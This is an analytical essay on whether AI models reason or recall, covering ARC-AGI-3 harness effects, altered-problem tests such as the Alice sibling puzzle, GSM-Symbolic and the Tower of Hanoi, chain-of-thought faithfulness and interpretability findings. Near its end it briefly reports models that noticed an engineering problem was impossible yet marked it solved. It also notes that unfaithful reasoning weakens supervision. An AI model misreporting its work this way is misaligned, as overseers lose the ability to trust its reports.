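Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model at the launch in March. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 in September, a huge improvement in two months. The ARC-AGI-3 column in *Results* shows a rise from 7.78% to 99.95%, which is misleading because the harness changed along with the model. *Results* doesn't name the harness behind each score, but its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is far above that model's score with the standard harness, so it presumably comes from the provider's harness.

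### Memory or reasoning

In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, could barely play these games. Their *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

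The researchers kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and turned on *compaction*, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the changes to its memory.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". With the provider's harness, they all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier thoughts, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. If Astra had lacked the reasoning ability that these games require, effort should have made a big difference with both harnesses, but it did so only with the standard one.

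Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with reasoning effort set to "none", twice its score at "low". Perhaps a model that can't reason privately thinks more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, setting effort to "low" hurt the score by moving useful thoughts into private reasoning, which the harness deletes. This is a guess, as ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

Memory explains most of the gap between Astra's own two scores, but the improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, must come largely from the model itself. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol got only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got 99.9% on the private ones. With the standard harness, Astra's score was also about eight times Sol's.

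The foundation has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same interface, and the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. Still, the provider's harness seems closer to how people play, because a human tester remembers from one move to the next why she pressed a key. With the standard harness, a model plays more like someone who forgets everything after each move except what they wrote down.

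Deciding what to write down is also a skill. Claude Fable 5.2 was fairly good at it, scoring 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score under another set of conditions, was noticeably worse at 70.3%. Models also need this skill in long projects, where they depend on their notes.

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% with the standard harness. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80% and kept the better score, but the reruns can't account for most of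 the 82-point difference. A model from July could evidently carry out each step when a harness specified the steps.

It is debatable whether that counts as the model's own abstract reasoning. Schema's designers supplied the method, but not the rules of any game. We give science students credit for what they find even when a teacher has told them to form a hypothesis and test it. The model would get less credit under Chollet's definition, because choosing a good method for an unfamiliar problem is part of what he wants to measure. This is less of a problem with the provider's harness, which gives the model no guidance on how to play.

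### Comparisons with people

ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle experience or ability. In a run at maximum effort with the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer moves per level.

The median includes only people who finished the level, so Astra outperformed typical successful players. OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, even GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its memory kept was not very far below the average tester's score.

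The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread in the same way. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Some people can therefore solve each game without training, but few could solve them all.

The human figures for the grid puzzles have a similar problem. Two people tested on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online found average scores of 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation set. Models that now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 are well above both averages, but they were tested on different puzzles.

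ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games. It thought a model might need to explore far more than a person. Brute-force methods did, but the strongest language models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

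A more basic problem is that counting moves measures only the experience a player gets *within* the game. Chollet's definition also includes what the player already knew, and Astra had learned an enormous amount in training. People have prior knowledge too, from childhood and arguably from evolution. The test treats both kinds of prior knowledge as comparable because only core knowledge is supposed to help. If some of Astra's training helped in other ways, the 96% figure can't rule out that Astra needed very few moves but was still a less efficient learner than a person by Chollet's full definition.

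Very small networks can solve some ARC puzzles. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues discuss in their 2025 competition report, has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This year, according to Faisal, a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

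These scores are far below the best ones, but CompressARC shows that gradient descent can sometimes find a new rule from three or four examples without training on internet-scale text. This is evidence against the view that neural networks can only interpolate within a huge store of training data.

A program with no neural network can also score in the low teens on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that fit the examples. It got 13.33% on the public puzzles, about the same as the third-placed entry in the 2025 competition got on the private ones. Scores above 90% are much harder to explain by simple search.

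### Right answers from wrong rules

As the made-up puzzle shows, a solver can get the right answer from a rule the designer didn't intend. The games make this easier to detect because a player has to keep using the rule on later levels. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two earlier models, which both scored below 1%. It used other AI models to compare the two models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

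In one game about pushing things and matching shapes, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won that way, so the result would have looked like a success if the game had ended there. On the second level the theory failed, and Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Opus also had trouble combining facts it had noticed. In the paint game, it had seen by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint, but it never concluded that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the target.

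Both models also mistook new games for the many they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. The game looked familiar, and the model carried over Breakout's whole set of rules, which is the kind of failure sceptics expect from a system that matches surface features.

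GPT-6 Astra plays quite differently. Its notes record where the objects are, what each control does and which moves should come next, in a sort of algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. In another test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A player that works this way can discover that its theory is wrong, which Opus failed to do.

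ARC Prize hasn't published a count of how often Astra wins a level with a mistaken theory, but Astra's scores suggest this doesn't happen much. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones and count for more, so a player with the wrong rules would usually get stuck or waste moves, and Astra did neither.

The grid puzzles give weaker evidence because they have no second level, and a system like Frieder's checks its programs mainly against the examples. In the made-up puzzle, a program that counted cells would pass every example and get the test right. A score of 95% on the ordinary puzzles therefore doesn't show whether a system found the intended rule or an unintended one. The programs do make the rule visible, so a researcher could read them, or run them on a new grid where the two rules give different answers.

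### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation thinks that training on similar puzzles has inflated scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code unprompted in its reasoning, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much such training helped.

Synthetic puzzles helped in the competition, and the team that won in 2025 relied heavily on them and on test-time training. Public puzzles are a less reliable test than private ones. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq notes that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private puzzles, which developers can't download, than on public ones.

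Comparing scores on the grids and the games also raises doubts about whether the grids measure a general ability to find rules. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. A general ability to find rules should have helped more in the games. One explanation for the gap is practice on grids. Another is that the games also require exploration and memory, and these models may have played them with the standard harness. Both probably contribute.

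Even a well-practised model can't solve the private puzzles by recall alone, because each has its own rule. The model has to work out which of the ideas it knows are relevant and how they fit together. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. But they contrast this with human reasoning, which they think isn't tied to subject knowledge. That seems to overstate how general human reasoning is, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about cricket.

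The ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to explain by practice. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so training on the public games should help only a little. A developer could still have trained a model on thousands of invented games. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI did this. If OpenAI did, Astra may have learned a general approach to small grid games, such as trying each control once and looking for a target picture. That would make the result weaker evidence of efficient learning, although Astra would still have to work out each game's particular rules by playing it.

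### What ARC Prize declines to conclude

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" in what models can do, but also writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the test wouldn't prove general intelligence. Its reasons are sensible. The games are small, each action has a predictable effect, and every game has a definite goal that a player can reach. A new job or a scientific question often has none of these features.

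Chollet suggested in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, it hasn't arrived as long as the foundation can still make such a test, and the foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4. But each test has stayed difficult for less time than the one before: about five years for ARC-AGI-1, little more than a year for ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months for ARC-AGI-3.

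The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about limits than common-sense questions in text, because people have written an enormous amount about dropped glasses and dirty cars but nobody had written about these games. A network that could only recall or slightly adapt its training data should have failed at them, as models did in March. The scores since then make such a severe limit unlikely. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn from as little as a person does, because nobody knows how much of Astra's training prepared it for games like these.

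## Shallow reasoning and what happens when problems are altered

Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game with a mistaken theory about what a click did, and the theory failed on the second level. Critics suspect that many of the right answers models give also come from flawed reasoning. They call a model's reasoning *shallow* if it relies on surface cues or remembered patterns and so stops working when these change. Researchers check for this with *altered-problem tests*, in which they change details that should not affect the answer, or one that should, and see whether the model's answer is still correct.

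"Shallow" can mean at least four things, and each predicts a different result:

| Claim | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The model recalls answers | It does well on published problems and badly on new versions, often giving the old answer to the new question |
| It relies on surface cues | It goes wrong when the wording suggests one thing and the content requires another, and its errors follow the cue |
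| It can't combine known steps at greater length | It solves short versions and fails long ones, even if it knows every step |
| Its written reasoning didn't produce its answer | Deleting or changing the written steps leaves the answer the same |

One of these can be true of a model without the others. A model that has memorised nothing could still give a wrong answer when a problem includes an irrelevant number. A model that produces its explanation only after settling on an answer may still have reached that answer through sound reasoning inside the network.

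### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have?

Alice's brother has five sisters, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, however many brothers she has. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a model's wrong answer in full. The model correctly writes that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but it leaves out Alice herself and concludes that he must have four sisters, as she does. It adds that it has double-checked the reasoning and found no mistakes.

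The puzzle first appeared in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). The full study came out in January 2026, when Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, reported results for four versions:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

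They tested each model on each version at least 30 times. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of that period stayed below 40%, and many were never right. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4, for example, was right nearly every time on the fourth version and almost never on the third.

The versions differ in word order as well as in their numbers, because two of them mention the brothers first and two the sisters. Some of the swings may therefore come from the order, which makes their cause harder to identify. Such swings would still be a failure of the models, since the order doesn't affect the answer.

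Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same kind of family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is also M + 1. Models that almost always failed the original puzzle did well on this question, so they could do the arithmetic and knew that Alice was a girl, but they had trouble taking her brother's perspective.

One result suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled the puzzle's answer instead of working it out. The model, released soon after the puzzle became public, solved it almost every time and also managed a version about Bob instead of Alice, but it did very badly on a variant that the researchers hadn't yet published. In one version of the variant, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven). To see whether training on the original could cause such a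 gap, the researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the original puzzle. Its score on that puzzle rose from about zero to nearly perfect, but it still did poorly on the variant. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, though this is uncertain because the puzzle had been public for only about a month when Anthropic released the model.

Reasoning models did better. The researchers tested them on a version of the problem about friends, in which everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else. They compared the results with scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students.

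| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

The model in the middle row is a smaller network trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It can solve most of the competition problems, yet it almost never works out how many female friends Alice's male friend has. At least in this case, a high score on hard problems did not guarantee success on an easy one. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on the friends puzzle and its harder variants, and their scores varied little between most versions. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

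The researchers say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the original puzzle. That is probably right for people who are paying attention, though many would answer "four" the first time they heard it. But people wouldn't usually get it right every time with one set of numbers and wrong every time with another.

The newest of the study's main models date from January 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. Another weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that the study uses only close variants of a single puzzle.

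### New names, new numbers and five small kiwis

Researchers at Apple had already tried a broader approach in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting problems.

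They also made the problems longer. One problem was originally to find the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In the longest version, the price drops again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. The call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

Each problem in a final set had an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as he did on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

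| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Even the small models scored well above zero in the second column, so the models were not only recalling answers. Most did somewhat better on the original problems, which suggests some contamination, although the drop for GPT-4o was only a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the effect is disputed. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so luck on a few of them can move it by several points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that a proper statistical test has to allow for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test, but acknowledge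 that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Harder arithmetic probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers kept the numbers close to the original range. They also tested two of the models on plain addition, and both were nearly perfect with numbers of up to four digits.

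The extra clauses made the small models perform much worse and GPT-4o slightly worse. But o1-preview did no worse on the longest problems than on the ordinary ones. This was an early sign that reasoning models had less trouble combining steps, at least when only a few were added.

All the models, including o1-preview, did much worse with the irrelevant clause. In one problem, someone buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Some models improved considerably when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, but others improved little. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without really understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

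That is a reasonable description of the kiwi mistake, which follows the cue as the second claim predicts. But some of the problems are a bit unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins when the buyer plans to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could sensibly assume that the problem wouldn't mention it unless it affected the answer. People make this kind of mistake too. When teachers tell children that a ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and ask how old the captain is, many add the two numbers. School problems have taught them to use every number they are given, and models are trained on many such problems.

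This study tested models only up to o1-preview, and nobody seems to have rerun it on 2026 models. The closest check on newer models is the "red herring overload" category in Tang's trick questions from March 2026. The models he tested averaged 70% on it, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 93%. The category has only five questions, which is enough to see that irrelevant details still mislead some models, but too few to measure how often.

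### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this one. They gave every riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also tested 100 people.

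| | Real riddles | Riddles without a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On riddles with no trick, 90.8% of the models' errors came from inventing a clever answer that the riddle didn't need. The people tended to make the opposite mistake, taking real riddles too literally.

To test for recall directly, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which would be very unlikely unless the riddles were in their training data. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the version without the trick. This connects the first two claims, because a familiar opening works as a surface cue that brings up a memorized answer that no longer fits.

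The comparison with people is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the people didn't know the original riddles and the models often did. Fascendini and colleagues left out trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, which was sensible for measuring how people solve riddles. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer without thinking that the horse is called Friday.

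The models also had to answer without extended reasoning and explain themselves in one sentence. A reasoning model that first wrote "Friday, Saturday, Sunday, Monday" would probably notice that there was nothing to explain. The results are therefore good evidence about quick answers but weaker evidence about what the same models can do with more time to think. Performance also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed when the trick had been removed and was right 91% of the time across both kinds of riddle, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

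### Making the puzzle longer

Testing the third claim requires a problem whose rules stay the same while only its length grows. The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

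"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's score fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

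Two other results seemed to show something worse than carelessness. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it was usually far below its 64,000-token limit. And when the researchers put the complete solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, the model failed at about the same point.

Within days there was a reply, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections:

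- **Length of the answer.** At about ten tokens a move, the full solution for 13 discs no longer fits in 64,000 tokens. Models sometimes say that they are stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the researchers counted every attempt as a failure.
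- **The form of the answer.** Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, the same kind of models nearly always wrote a correct one.

The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable was right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also raises it, and the Apple team has since limited its River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs and removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures, because the models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

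The length limit explains much less of the models' failures than it first seemed to. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before their answers would have reached the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight discs and within roughly the first 100 moves for ten.

The program is reasonable evidence that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. It doesn't show that the models can carry out the solution themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they could have recalled the program. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to letting students use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the students can do the work.

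A simpler explanation covers much of the Tower of Hanoi result. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
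| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, its score collapses between five and ten discs even though it reasons equally well throughout. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, roughly where the early mistakes in the study came. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand, with no discs to look at, would probably make a mistake too.

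The Apple team argues against a version of this explanation. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and DeepSeek-R1 still failed when the researchers removed the randomness. That rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model that always picks the most probable move can still make mistakes.

However, a fixed error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but usually went wrong by about the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. If so, the River Crossing failure is better evidence for the first claim than for the third.

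Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, then lengthened the task. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when the text contained their earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect and let models complete much longer tasks.

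If small errors are the problem, catching them should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this with the Tower of Hanoi. It splits the puzzle into single moves, gives each move to several fresh copies of a model, and lets them vote. The system finished a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, although single models rarely got past six discs. This shows that the individual steps were well within the models' ability, but it isn't evidence that a model would organise the work this way itself, because people supplied the splitting and the voting.

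Apparently no one has published a rerun of the Apple puzzles on the leading models of 2026. The long engineering projects those models work on are a different kind of test, because a programmer or a model can run the code and fix what broke, while one bad move in a thousand ruins the answer in the Tower of Hanoi test.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The wrong answer about Alice's brother came with a neat explanation. The model may have reached "four" through that explanation, or it may have settled on "four" at the start and then written a justification. The text looks the same either way. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

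Conversely, Nezhurina and colleagues found that some of the few right answers from weak models came from completely wrong reasoning in which the mistakes happened to produce the right number. The researchers corrected these scores by hand.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests the faithfulness of a model's reasoning one step at a time. A step counts as necessary if deleting it changes the model's answer, and as sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. In a chain where each step builds on the last, most steps should be necessary and hardly any sufficient.

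They tested 16 models this way, on tasks such as school mathematics and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks, and 24% on the sixth, which used medical questions. Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect, though. Grok-4's reasoning mode did worse than its ordinary mode on the task about positive and negative sentences.

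*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* calls the unnecessary steps "decorative", which goes too far. Suppose a model solves the sibling puzzle in three steps:

1. Alice is a girl.
2. So her brother's sisters are her four sisters and Alice herself.
3. That makes five.

If someone deletes the first step, any good model will still say five, because it can easily fill in the gap. The step may still have helped the first time. We should therefore expect low scores from a strong model on easy tasks, and few tasks are easier for these models than deciding whether a sentence is positive. The result for o4-mini is more informative, because a model that had already settled on its answer wouldn't change it when a step was deleted. But OpenAI hides that model's private chain of thought, so the researchers were presumably deleting steps from its visible reply.

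*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many leading models answer more accurately when given meaningless filler text to process first, so some of their useful computation is not written out in their chain of thought.

Sometimes a model writes the right conclusion in its reply and then doesn't use it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test of models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on engineering problems with no solution. In some replies, the model pointed out the flaw but still marked the problem as solved, much as some models did with the slotted spoon.

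An unfaithful chain of thought is a serious problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning is shallow. People often decide first and explain later, and some of their decisions are very good. A network can likewise work out a correct answer internally and then describe its method badly. On long problems like the game with the cups, the model must also do some of the computation through its written steps, if the usual assumption about what a transformer can compute in one pass is right.

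### Which claims hold for current models

The claim that models mainly recall answers is no longer tenable. The best models do well on the private ARC-AGI-3 games and the new everyday scenarios in CORE-100, and nobody had published answers to either. Memory can still interfere with quick answers, as it did with the riddles.

The claim that models follow surface cues has the best support. It holds for quick answers in most of the models tested on the riddles, and with reasoning switched on, it still holds for many models on questions like the car-wash test. But models vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave a trick answer when a riddle had no trick, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched people on the everyday scenarios. These results suggest that training models in roughly this way doesn't always make them follow such cues. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have no published results on either test,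 so it isn't clear how much of the weakness remains in the strongest models.

Models can combine long sequences of steps, since they can complete days of engineering work and win the later levels of an unfamiliar game. The third claim remains true only in that models have a small error rate, which ruins a very long calculation if nothing catches the mistakes.

The fourth claim is partly true, since models do some of their computation outside the text and don't always act on what they write. We therefore have reason to distrust their explanations, and to find out how they reach their answers, we have to look inside the network.

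## What has been found inside the models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a very similar sentence in training. The answer alone can't show which happened. Asking about Oakland as well would help a little, but the model could have memorised that sentence too. More questions can rule out more shortcuts, but never all of them. Similarly, a right answer to the made-up grid puzzle couldn't show whether the solver compared shapes or counted cells.

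*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computation inside a neural network. Its researchers have a big advantage over brain scientists because they can record every number inside the network as the network processes a question, change a few of them, and let the computation continue. Their main difficulty is working out what the numbers represent.

### Tracing the question about Dallas

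For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called *activations*, which every layer reads and adds to. A single unit in the network usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. To address this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second network that approximately reproduces Claude's computation using 30 million *features* (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Few of these features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace which features activated which others.

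For the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these led the model to answer "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the Texas features also contributed.

These findings describe the second network, which might reach the answer differently from Claude, so the researchers also changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from the question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

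Claude could not have produced that answer from a memorised sentence about Dallas. It must have a second step that gives the capital of whichever state the first step supplies. Both facts still come from memory, so the experiment shows that Claude can do a modest kind of reasoning by combining them.

### Repeating the swap on newer models

One well-chosen question can't show how common such steps are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran similar tests on many more questions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for patterns in the activations that correspond to words the model might say. It measures how a tiny change to the activations h at one layer would change those at the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

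J = average of ∂h(last layer) ÷ ∂h(this layer).

The model already has a fixed matrix that turns last-layer activations into a score for every word. Applying J and then that matrix to a middle layer's activations gives a list of words the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

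The spider pattern might already partly represent "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that Claude uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses a subtler possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains responses that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might work out "French" and "capital" separately and add them to get Paris, without identifying France first. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude.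 But when he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so Qwen may be adding the two separately. They reproduced several of the other results but not the ones on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because Qwen is weaker or because they made a mistake.

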